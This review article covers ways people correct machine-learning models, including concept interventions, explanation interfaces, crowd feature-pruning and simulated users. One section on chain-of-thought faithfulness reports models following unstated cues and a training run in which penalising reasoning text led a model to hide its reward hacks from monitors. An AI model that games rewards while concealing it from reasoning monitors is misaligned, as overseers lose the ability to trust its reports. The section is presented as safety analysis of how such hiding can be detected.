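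Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, though the many obvious zeros, such as for purple feathers, raised the scores. A few people's were very inaccurate. On average, people set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. They often answered exactly 0 or 100, perhaps to save effort by ignoring unlikely options and rounding up likely ones.

Models trained only on definite concept labels performed poorly when given uncertain answers. Even a little simulated uncertainty markedly reduced the benefit of interventions, and real answers from people were even harder for the models to handle. Some of these answers corrected a wrong classification, but others made a correct one wrong. Training on uncertain concept labels helped, but too much uncertainty in the labels was harmful, and this training did not fully solve the problem with real answers.

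Asking people for a simple confidence rating avoids the sliders, but a developer has to turn the rating into a number before using it in an intervention. The original bird dataset let annotators mark their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and Collins and colleagues found that the number chosen for "probably" could change accuracy dramatically. It is also unclear which other answers the person considers possible. Someone who marks a beak as "probably" dagger-shaped may be certain that it isn't rounded, and models did worse when the researchers spread the doubt over every possible shape.

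Forcing people to answer yes or no may be worse. If someone can't see a bird's back, their recorded answer will be either a guess or the model's own value, and nobody can later distinguish it from an answer the person knew.

### Asking the right person about the right concept

If people make mistakes, correcting more concepts isn't always better. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, and had a procedure choose the concepts most likely to change the prediction:

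| Concepts corrected per robot | Always-right answers | Answers that are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The fallible expert helped most when answering a single question. Answering more questions mainly gave the expert chances to replace the model's correct values with wrong ones.

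An overall accuracy of 80% is also a poor guide to how useful a person will be, because a useful corrector has to be right about the concepts the bottleneck model gets wrong. A language model that answered about as many questions correctly as the simulated expert recovered only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the expert recovered 42%. The language model's errors were mostly about whether a robot had knees, which the bottleneck model couldn't detect.

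Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to decide for itself when to ask. For each concept, it can answer "present", "absent" or "defer", and a person supplies the value if it defers. It can also hand over the final label. Training aims to minimise a cost that counts 1 for each wrong value the model gives. Handing over costs λ, a price for the person's time, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The model should therefore defer when

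P(model is wrong) > λ + P(person is wrong)

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about faint stripes, a birdwatcher has a 20% chance, and λ is 0.1. The expected loss from deferring to the birdwatcher is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is less than 0.4, so the model should defer. If the model's chance of error were 25%, it should keep its own answer, even though the birdwatcher is more reliable. In either case, the model should not defer to a novice who is wrong 40% of the time.

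This has the model find the concepts that need attention, which people did poorly in the sparrow experiment. Asking people directly might also get answers from the third of participants who never clicked on anything. But the model can learn when to ask only from records of how the person, or similar people, answered earlier items. A person's accuracy could also change once the model sends them only the hard cases.

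The penalty λ is difficult to set. In a test on artificial data, when λ was below 0.05, the system left every final label to the human and scored 100%, because the simulated human never made a mistake. Other simulated experts were right 80% or 60% of the time. For a set of everyday photographs, Pugnana and colleagues used labels from real people but assumed that people's answers about the concepts were perfect. For bird photographs, they generated fallible concept answers from the annotators' recorded confidence and assumed that people always knew the species. None of these tests had people answer a model's questions live.

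## Correcting explanations written in words

Someone who can only mark "striped chest" as yes or no cannot say that a branch hides half the bird. Language models now write out their reasons, and people can reply in ordinary sentences. For a reply to correct the model, someone has to find the error in the stated reasoning and supply a better reason, and the model then has to behave differently. Any of these steps can succeed while the others fail, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

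### Finding the wrong step

Many language models write out step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find errors more easily when the working isn't a block of text. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and analysed the results of 125.

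Each student judged ten solutions to school maths problems as right or wrong, and named the faulty step in any they judged wrong. Nine of the solutions each contained a different type of error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that measures 10 six-inch tiles by 20. A solution that multiplied 60 inches by 120 inches and answered 7,200 square feet would have a unit error, since the area is 7,200 square inches, or 50 square feet.

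Each student used one of four formats. One was a graph that showed each quantity as a node and linked the nodes by operations.

| Format | Right verdicts | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

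All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text for judging solutions and locating errors, but the differences in time were not significant. The interactive formats also included a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own colour, so the graph format's results may not be due entirely to the graph itself.

The verdicts are hard to interpret because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Each student also saw only one sound solution, too few to show how often people object to good reasoning. Locating the error is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a random guess would find the wrong step only 14% to 25% of the time. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for verdicts, locations and times, so at least some of these figures must be misprints, but the separate comparisons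 with plain text all favour the interactive formats.

These students could check any step by redoing the arithmetic, but a patient reading a model's argument for a diagnosis has no similar way to check it. The students also only had to point to the faulty step, not correct it.

### Supplying a better reason

In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) asked 20 competitive soccer players with no programming background to explain a tactic while acting it out. Each wore a mixed-reality headset and took a position among virtual players. In one scenario, the player moves to the side of the field to lure a defender away from a teammate.

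A model that handles images and text turned the recording into a program. The players saw the program as a flow chart, with actions as nodes and conditions as arrows, and could click on any part and say what was wrong. They also watched an avatar carry out the program and explain its moves, and could pause it to object. Because time was short, each player could give at most one round of feedback on the chart and one on the avatar, and most gave only one round in total.

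Kim and colleagues measured the result in two ways. Correctness was the player's own rating of the avatar's performance against a list of requirements. Completeness compared the system's chart with one that the player had drawn:

completeness = (nodes in both charts + arrows in both charts) / (nodes + arrows in the player's chart)

If a player drew five nodes and five arrows, and the system's chart had four of those nodes and three of those arrows, completeness would be 70%. Completeness is a form of coverage, so unnecessary branches in the system's chart do not lower the score. Yet five of the 20 players found the charts hard to read as they grew, often because of redundant nodes and arrows.

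Before feedback, correctness averaged 70% and completeness 77%. Feedback raised completeness by an average of 16.68% (p = 0.03 in a one-sided test). Correctness rose by 6.87%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The completeness result covers only 12 of the 20 players. If the other eight players' charts did not change, the average gain across all 20 was about 10%.

The study had no comparison in which the model rewrote its program without feedback, so a second attempt alone might have helped. The players also drew their own charts after seeing both of the system's versions, and may have borrowed from them.

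How people explained themselves seems to have mattered. Ten players' first programs scored above 80% on correctness or completeness. Nine of these players had said what their actions were for, and seven had described what to do if the play went differently. Seven of the remaining ten players had left out one or the other.

Seven players' programs did not improve on either measure, although these players presumably knew their tactics. Four of the programs got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the interface didn't show which condition it was. Two players wanted the avatar to run in a curve, which the program's library of movements could not express. Two players relied on things they had said in their first recording, which the researchers had left out of the repair step to save time. One of them finished with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model treated this as an instruction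 and cut the program short. These counts add up to eight because at least one player had more than one of these problems.

This approach has an advantage over correcting a heat map because the flow chart comes from the program that controls the avatar, so changing the program's conditions changes both the chart and the avatar's behaviour. The avatar's spoken reasons are less dependable. In a sample program from Kim and colleagues, the avatar announces "Lane to teammate is clear, pass back", but a separate condition decides whether it passes, so a faulty repair could rewrite the announcement without changing the condition.

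### Telling people which reason is missing

The soccer players had to work out for themselves what the program had got wrong. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tried having a robot tell people what it was unsure about. People guided the robot's arm to teach it to carry a mug of coffee across a table. It had to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from people and a laptop.

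Suppose someone guides the arm three times, keeping the mug level each time but passing the laptop at 10, 25 and 40 centimetres. Perhaps the distance doesn't matter to them, or perhaps they were too busy watching the mug. Merker and colleagues describe the chance that a person demonstrates a particular path as

P(path) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

where φᵢ measures feature i along the path, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, the whole term is zero whatever the value of θᵢ, so the demonstrations contain no information about how much the person cares.

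Their software looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person had been paying attention to them. The robot then asks for new demonstrations with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".

Twelve people tried three kinds of request with a real robot arm. The robot either asked for demonstrations without saying why, first showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was unsure about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two features under each kind of request. The researchers then trained the robot and scored the paths it preferred against the true objectives:

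| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature worked significantly better, but this advantage depended on how the software used the demonstrations. When the request named the laptop, the software relied on the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and on the old ones for everything else, on the assumption that people had concentrated on the laptop. It didn't do this for the other two requests, because there was no way to know what people had concentrated on. When the researchers switched off this weighting, the score for naming the feature fell to −0.017, no better than the others. When they applied the weighting to all three requests, the differences were no longer significant, though a study of 12 people could easily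 miss a moderate effect.

Much of the benefit therefore came from the software having information about what the person's answer referred to. The box around the red sports car did not provide this information.

When the robot named the feature, most people reported concentrating on it, whereas people who had only watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature was the problem. But the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. In practice it would sometimes name the wrong one, and the software would then learn from demonstrations of something the robot had already learned. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred to see the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked seeing the path said that it gave them something concrete to fix.

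### When the written reason is not the real one

The robot's features and the soccer program's conditions partly determine behaviour, but a chain of thought is more loosely connected to the answer. A model reads a question x, writes some reasoning r, and then produces an answer from both. The reasoning often matters, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes it as helping models with harder problems. But the answer can also depend on something in the question that the reasoning leaves out, and in that case correcting the reasoning may not change the answer.

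Chua and Evans (2025), in *Inference-Time-Compute*, tested for this by adding a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". Models sometimes switched their answer to D, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the cue. If it doesn't, a person who reads the reasoning can't object to the cue, and may instead criticize an argument about chemistry when the model chose D because of the professor's opinion.

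The problem also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that models asked separately "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times. Preliminary evidence suggests that the models had a bias towards "yes" or "no" and wrote arguments to fit it. Correcting a fact in one of these arguments wouldn't remove the bias. The rate of these contradictions was as high as 13% for one production model, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched on. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the figures cover only one kind of unfaithful reasoning.

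Newer models may leave more of their reasoning out of the text. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally discouraged a model from writing down bad reasons. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing code that simply returns the answers the tests expect.

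Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong, gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

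These figures allow a rough estimate of what happened to the hacks themselves. The table below assumes that the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the associated features, and starts from 100 hacks:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, openly discussed hacks fell by about 10%, while silent hacks roughly quadrupled. Hacking-related terms fell by 61%, so the model may have used fewer of them even when it discussed a hack.

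In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The comparison covers only the language, so the 26% increase may have had another cause, such as the model getting better at finding shortcuts during training.

No person gave feedback in this run, but a correction could have the same effect. Suppose someone strikes out the sentence "I'll just return the expected answer", and a developer trains the model to avoid writing such sentences. The model can satisfy this training by returning the expected answer without saying so. Unlike a gradient penalty, which targets how strongly a feature affects the output, this training targets only what the model writes. Dragan and Popa use the run to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write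 in their reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that models can't easily disguise their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, reports that leading models had little control over their written reasoning, and calls this reassuring for safety. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, with very strong control. Even a model with little control might change its reasoning under repeated training pressure, as the one in Google's run did, without intending to hide anything.

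### Repairing the explanation or repairing the model

A correction can remove a bad reason from the text of an explanation while that reason still affects what the model does. To find out whether the correction repaired the model as well as the explanation, researchers have to measure the model's behaviour without relying on its written reasoning.

The professor cue provides a simple way to do this. Researchers can ask 100 questions with and without the cue, before and after a correction, and count how often the cue changes the answer. With invented numbers, the results might be:

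| | Before the correction | Only the explanation repaired | The model repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that switch because of the cue | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Switches where the reasoning mentions the cue | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Switches where it does not | 10 | 28 | 4 |
| Share of switches not mentioned | 33% | 93% | 80% |

The number of switches distinguishes the two kinds of repair, whereas mentions of the cue fall sharply in both. The share of switches that go unmentioned is misleading by itself, because it rises even for the repaired model, which follows the professor far less often. For the same reason, the rise from 11.2% to 36.4% in Google's run would not by itself show that the model was hacking more. The evidence for that is the increase in hacking-related features of the solutions.

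Shortcuts in code need a different test, because there may be no cue to remove. Researchers can run the code on new inputs, where a program with hard-coded answers will fail. If people or software judge the solutions instead, they should not see the model's reasoning, because a model could appear to improve just by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

If a step in a calculation is wrong, a developer can replace it with the right one and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes accordingly, the model was using that step. Like an intervention on a concept, this fixes one answer but doesn't change the model.

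A more lasting repair could use the person's objection to choose new training examples. If someone notices that a model defers to professors, developers can add questions where the professor is often wrong and reward only the right answers. This is the same idea as CAIPI's altered copies. It doesn't directly reward or penalize the model's reasoning, so people can keep checking that reasoning for other bugs.

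## Simulated users, real users and the human-factors gap

Researchers have to measure a model before and after a correction to find out whether the correction repaired it. They need to know how accurate the model is when the spurious feature doesn't help, how much it still relies on that feature, and how much of people's time the improvement took.

### Measuring the updated model

Accuracy should come from data in which the spurious feature is missing or no longer predicts the label, such as the web pages from outside the newsgroups. Studies of text often report F1 scores instead of accuracy. For one class,

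F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of items the model put in the class that belong there, and R is the share of the class's items that it found. Macro F1 is the average over the classes, so a model can't score well by ignoring one of them. A program that filed every Enron message under Personal would be 76% accurate, but its macro F1 would be only 0.43.

To measure remaining reliance, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, propose a "wrong reason" score:

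WR = highlighted pixels inside the spurious region / all pixels inside the spurious region

They ignore negative attributions, scale the rest to between 0 and 1, and count a pixel as highlighted if its value exceeds the average over all the test images. If the heat map highlights four of a grey square's 16 pixels, WR is 25%.

This score can be no more accurate than the heat map it is based on. On the digits with grey squares, the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues reduced WR from 23% to 0% when measured with input gradients, which the penalty acts on directly. WR fell only from 39% to 13% when measured with Grad-CAM, and from 60% to 32% with LIME. A fair test therefore needs an explanation method that played no part in the training. Better still, researchers can change the feature itself and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did with tags on X-rays.

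The cost in human time can be a simple ratio:

gain per minute = (score after feedback − score of the control) / minutes people spent

The newsgroup classifier's accuracy rose from 57% to 74% in just under 11 minutes, or about 1.6 percentage points per minute, with the uncorrected classifier as the control. If ten people answer every question, the total should include the time each of them spends. Computing time matters too, because people may have to wait for explanations and retraining. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that none of the 15 studies in their survey considered the combined efficiency of explaining, collecting feedback and updating the model.

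### Ruling out other causes of a gain

The choice of control matters as much as the choice of measure. A model retrained after people correct it has also had more training, so one control should be a model given the same amount of extra training without feedback.

Another control should use random corrections, with the same number and size of masks as people drew but in arbitrary places. A penalty can help by keeping a network simpler, whatever the masks cover, and random masks would reveal this effect. Ghitu and colleagues suspected that weight decay had a similar effect.

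A third group should spend the same amount of time labelling items. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiment with sports emails, labels alone gave the weak classifier most of the improvement that named words did. Naming three words probably takes longer than choosing a sport, so the advantage of named words may have been even smaller per minute of people's time.

### Improvements with real people

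In 2015, Todd Kulesza and colleagues compared the F1 score of EluciDebug, the email program that let people adjust the weights of words, with that of a classifier whose users had spent the same time labelling messages. They report that explanatory debugging increased people's understanding of the program by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system.

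This is some of the best evidence that explanation-based feedback can be worth people's time. But EluciDebug's users both saw explanations and could adjust words, so the comparison with labelling can't separate their effects. EluciDebug also used a naive Bayes classifier, whose weights people could change directly, so the task was easier than it would be with a neural network.

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, tried to give people similar control over neural networks. Their networks summarised each text as 30 numbers, called features, and a final layer of weights turned these into a score for each class. For each feature, the researchers drew a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly in the training texts. Workers on Mechanical Turk then said which class the cloud suggested, if any. In the debugging experiments, the researchers switched off a feature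 if most of the ten workers did not choose the class it supported in the network.

The final layer calculates

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

where f holds the 30 features, W the weights and b a constant for each class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Q starts as a grid of ones. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero removes the feature from every class's score. The researchers then retrained the final layer and left the rest of the network alone.

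They first tested whether the workers' judgements contained useful information, by ranking the features according to the workers' ratings and switching off ten at a time. The macro F1 scores were:

| Features switched off | Restaurant reviews | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| The ten rated worst | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| The ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| The ten rated best | 0.676 | 0.744 |

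The last three rows all remove the same number of features, so the differences come from which features the workers preferred. Comparing these rows is nearly as good as having a control with random corrections. The method worked less well on a bidirectional LSTM, a type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. On restaurant reviews, switching off its ten best-rated features barely changed the score (0.798, against 0.799 originally), while switching off the middle ten lowered it more (0.785). The researchers suspect that the word clouds did not accurately show what this network's features detected.

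Another experiment again used the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, without their headers and footers. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers switched off about 14 of the 30 features, many of which responded to names such as Keith and Gregg. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from other sources. For a classifier of clothing reviews, which had no such obvious artefact, the workers rejected six features, and the gains on other kinds of reviews were smaller. One of the rejected features responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which were common in positive reviews.

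### When the crowd made a model worse

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried to reduce gender bias. One classifier labelled people as surgeons or nurses based on short biographies, and another labelled messages as abusive or harmless. The researchers told the workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class. They measured bias by adding the difference between the error rate for texts about men and the overall rate to the same difference for texts about women. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of all harmless messages, but 5% of those that mention men and 20% of those that mention women, the false-positive gap is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The false-negative gap is the same sum for missed cases.

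| | Features off | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, workers' answers | 11 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, one strict annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abuse, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abuse, workers' answers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abuse, one strict annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

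The workers made the biography classifier much less biased, but they made the abuse classifier more biased, mainly by increasing its false-positive gap. Many of its features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. The workers reasonably said that these phrases suggested abuse, so the features stayed on. They had no way to keep a feature's response to insults while removing its response to gender. The strict annotator switched off every feature that involved gendered words, which reduced both gaps but lowered macro F1 by four points.

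Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni later cited gender bias in abuse detection as a bug on which FIND worked well. It did work well with the strict annotator's decisions, but not with the crowd's. The same software made the same classifier better or worse depending on who answered and by what rule.

Neither of these debugging experiments had a control that switched off randomly chosen features or a group that labelled texts. Switching off half of a network's features simplifies it, which might help on unfamiliar texts even if the features were chosen at random. The method also takes a lot of work. With ten workers per word cloud, 30 features require 300 answers. BERT, a larger language network, has 768 features before its final layer and would need 7,680 answers. The researchers suggest switching off larger components of such networks instead.

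### A benchmark without people

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods of using corrections, but a program supplied the corrections instead of people. Its masks marked the spurious region exactly or, for HINT, the valid one. Two of the tests used pictures of digits and clothing with grey squares in the corners. Without corrections, the networks classified 78.9% of the test digits and 58.3% of the test clothing correctly, compared with 98.8% and 89.1% for networks trained on pictures without squares.

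The researchers also tried two kinds of faulty masks. Incomplete masks covered only the top half of the right region, and arbitrary masks covered a small rectangle that touched neither the square nor the object. This table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | Digits, correct | Digits, incomplete | Digits, arbitrary | Clothing, correct | Clothing, incomplete | Clothing, arbitrary |
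|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradients (Ross and colleagues) | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps (Schramowski and colleagues) | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR, a penalty that uses second derivatives | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP, a penalty on a region's contribution | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
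| HINT, a reward for valid regions | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Altered copies, as in CAIPI | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

The arbitrary masks show why a control is necessary. CDEP improved accuracy on the digits by 18.2 points with correct masks and by 17.8 points with arbitrary ones, so almost none of the improvement came from the information in the masks. A study that tested CDEP with real people and no such control could have credited the participants with knowledge they never supplied. With RBR, arbitrary masks instead reduced accuracy so much that the researchers think training collapsed and left the network guessing.

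Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete feedback is nearly as good as correct feedback. That holds for some methods, but altered copies lost most of their benefit because part of the grey square remained in every copy. The faulty masks were also fairly harmless, since none of them marked the digit or garment itself as something to ignore, which is the mistake a radiologist makes by masking a valid shadow.

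The third test used photographs of skin lesions, some of which had a coloured patch beside the lesion. None of the six methods raised accuracy above the original 88.4%, although most reduced reliance on the patch, measured by WR. With Ross and colleagues' penalty, for example, WR fell from 33% to 17% on input gradients. The researchers then noticed that the corrected network's heat maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which may be another spurious feature. They see this as a benefit of the method, because removing one shortcut revealed the next. But the discovery depended on the researchers looking at the heat maps, since a program with stored masks for the patches could not have detected the corners.

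### The case for simulated users

A simulated user is a program that supplies corrections from stored annotations in place of a person. The most obvious reason to use one is to save time. The digit experiment had a mask for each of 60,000 training images. Even at six seconds per image, the time limit in the face experiments, a person would need 100 hours to draw them once, and the researchers trained every method five times. Some simulated users are even simpler. In one of Teso and Kersting's text experiments, a statistical procedure chose 20% of the words as relevant, and the simulated user rejected any other word that LIME highlighted.

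Simulations are also repeatable. If two methods receive identical masks, any difference in their results comes from the methods, not the participants. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that user studies are hard to replicate because the results depend on the interface, the wording, the participants and the incentives. However, the masks in the benchmark were identical partly because they did not depend on what the network's explanation showed. A real person might object to a Grad-CAM map but accept a LIME explanation of the same prediction, so a fair comparison of two methods may require different corrections for each.

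The best argument for simulated users is that they isolate the algorithm. If a method fails when every correction is right, developers know the corrections didn't cause the failure, and they can fix or abandon the method before recruiting anyone. This is a good reason to begin with a simulation, but accurate masks don't necessarily show a method at its best. On the clothing images, HINT gained 21 points from incomplete masks and nothing from complete ones.

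### What a stored answer leaves out

Unlike a simulated user of this kind, real people misread explanations, get tired, and comment on one feature while ignoring four others, as the studies of credit scores, blackjack and income predictions found. They also disagree with each other, whereas stored annotations usually contain one answer per item. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni add interruptions and frustration, and conclude that researchers can't study such factors thoroughly with simulations alone.

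The simulated user also knows what the bug is before the experiment begins. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of spurious features and ways to remove them, notes that many remedies depend on prior knowledge of the shortcut, so someone has to detect it first. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, people often found this difficult. A simulation that starts with a mask of the hospital tag leaves out the detection step.

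Researchers can make a simulated user less perfect by adding random mistakes. *DxHF* (2025), a study of how people compare two pieces of text written by an AI, does this with a setting called rationality, or β. A language model scores each text for helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the simulated person chooses text A over text B with probability

P(A) = exp(β·s_A) / (exp(β·s_A) + exp(β·s_B))

where s_A and s_B are the scores. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, a β of 0 means a coin toss, a β of 5 gives A a 73% chance, and a β of 10 gives it 88%. The same formula could decide whether a simulated user confirms or changes a highlighted region.

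But many human mistakes are not random. Suppose 11 workers judge a word cloud and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 8% of the time, but a vote doesn't help if they all misunderstand the question in the same way. The workers who kept the phrases about "terrible girls" gave a sensible answer to the question on the screen rather than making random errors. A simulation with random noise would probably have predicted that a majority vote would fix the problem.

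### Language models as stand-ins

Unlike a stored mask, a language model can read an explanation and respond to it. Researchers have begun to use language models in place of people for related tasks, mostly rating or labelling. *Explainable Recommendation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2025) compared a language model with human annotators at judging how informative and persuasive explanations of recommendations were. In six of 12 comparisons, the model's rankings correlated more closely with people's rankings than people's did with each other.

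The model could agree with people more than they agree with each other simply because its opinions are close to the average. A rater like that tends to agree with everyone fairly well, while two people with unusual opinions may disagree sharply. A simulated user can therefore have high average agreement and still miss much of the variation between people. High agreement is also weak evidence that the model can simulate people's corrections, since someone can recognise a poor explanation without knowing how to fix it.

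*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tries to reproduce individual annotators instead of an average one. Given a question and an annotator's identity, a model predicts that person's label and explanation. In some versions it also sees examples of the person's earlier answers. The researchers also trained software to identify who wrote a set of explanations, and it did much better when it had several by the same person. So people seem to have consistent habits of explanation, which would count as errors if compared with a single reference answer.

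Results can also depend on what information researchers give a simulated user. In *ELABORATION* (2025), a benchmark for people and language models that write programs together, o1-mini simulates both a student and a teacher who comment on code. The student relies on the model's own knowledge, while the teacher can consult the benchmark's full dataset. Unsurprisingly, the teacher's comments helped more. A simulated radiologist with access to the reference masks would also give good feedback, but we would learn little about real people from either simulation.

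Researchers should test a simulated user on the same items as real people before relying on it for corrections. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) has a suitable design for ratings. Six language models evaluate comments on answers to high-school biology questions, once without any data from learners and once with learners' profiles and examples of their evaluations. The researchers then compare the results with real learners' judgements. For corrections, the comparison would also have to include which good reasons the simulated user rejects and what happens afterwards to the model being corrected.

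### Where the gap lies

Researchers have described the human-factors gap for years. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni called in 2021 for tests with potential end users, "not just via simulation or crowdsourcing". Teso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many recent studies tend to rely on simulated interactions. They attributed this to the effort of organising user studies and the engineering needed to update a model quickly while a participant waits. Pesenti and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that "most works focus on algorithmic, rather than human, factors".

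These statements could suggest that hardly anyone has tested the methods on people, but the studies in the 2021 survey don't bear this out:

| Who gave the feedback | Studies |
|---|---|
| Participants the researchers selected | 7 |
| Crowdsourced participants | 3 |
| Simulated users | 4 |
| Not reported | 1 |

Two-thirds of the studies in the survey involved people. The share may be lower in work on images, because the survey covers only language processing and its search targeted work that uses human feedback. Even so, a lack of participants can't be the whole problem.

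The choice of models contributes to this gap. Five of the ten studies with people used naive Bayes classifiers, which can be interpreted directly, and only four used neural networks of any kind. All four simulated studies used logistic regression, which is equally interpretable. So we can learn little from even the simulations in this group about whether a correction reaches the right part of a neural network.

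Most of the studies also didn't assess the corrections themselves. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, such studies typically compare a model's performance before and after debugging, or compare several versions of one system. If the model doesn't improve, we can't tell whether the people or the algorithm failed, and even an improvement doesn't show that most of the corrections were right. Pesenti and colleagues did score every correction, but their face detector was fictitious, so they couldn't measure how the corrections would have affected it.

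Results are also hard to combine across studies because each study has its own interface, task and measure. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni say that we therefore know little about which explanations or kinds of feedback work best across settings, and they propose a standard benchmark. All 15 studies used English texts, and five used the 20 Newsgroups messages, whose bugs are unusually easy to see.

### Bugs that people have to find

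A benchmark needs bugs that researchers understand but participants don't notice immediately. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a collection of models with planted bugs, called decoys. An earlier decoy inserted the word "text" at random places in positive film reviews and "video" in negative ones. This produced sentences like "the performances take text the movie to a higher level", so anyone reading a few reviews could spot the problem without an explanation.

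Idahl and colleagues made a subtler decoy by deleting every negative review that contained the word "movie" from the data. Each remaining review was still an ordinary sentence, but "movie" now predicted a positive label. They describe a decoy's strength with two quantities:

productivity = reviews with the word that have its most common label / all reviews with the word

coverage = reviews with the word / all reviews

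Suppose there are 10,000 reviews, and "movie" appears in 300 positive and 300 negative ones. Its productivity is 0.5, so it is useless as a clue. If someone deletes the 300 negative reviews that contain it, its productivity rises to 1 and its coverage is 300/9,700, or 3.1%. For the model to learn a decoy, the decoy needs high enough productivity and coverage, and it has to be simpler or more reliable than the clues already in the data.

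Researchers should then check that the model learned the decoy. Idahl and colleagues trained BERT on the altered reviews and found that it classified only 47.5% of the test reviews containing "movie" correctly, about the same as guessing. Overall accuracy might barely have revealed this, since the decoy affected fewer than 3.3% of the reviews.

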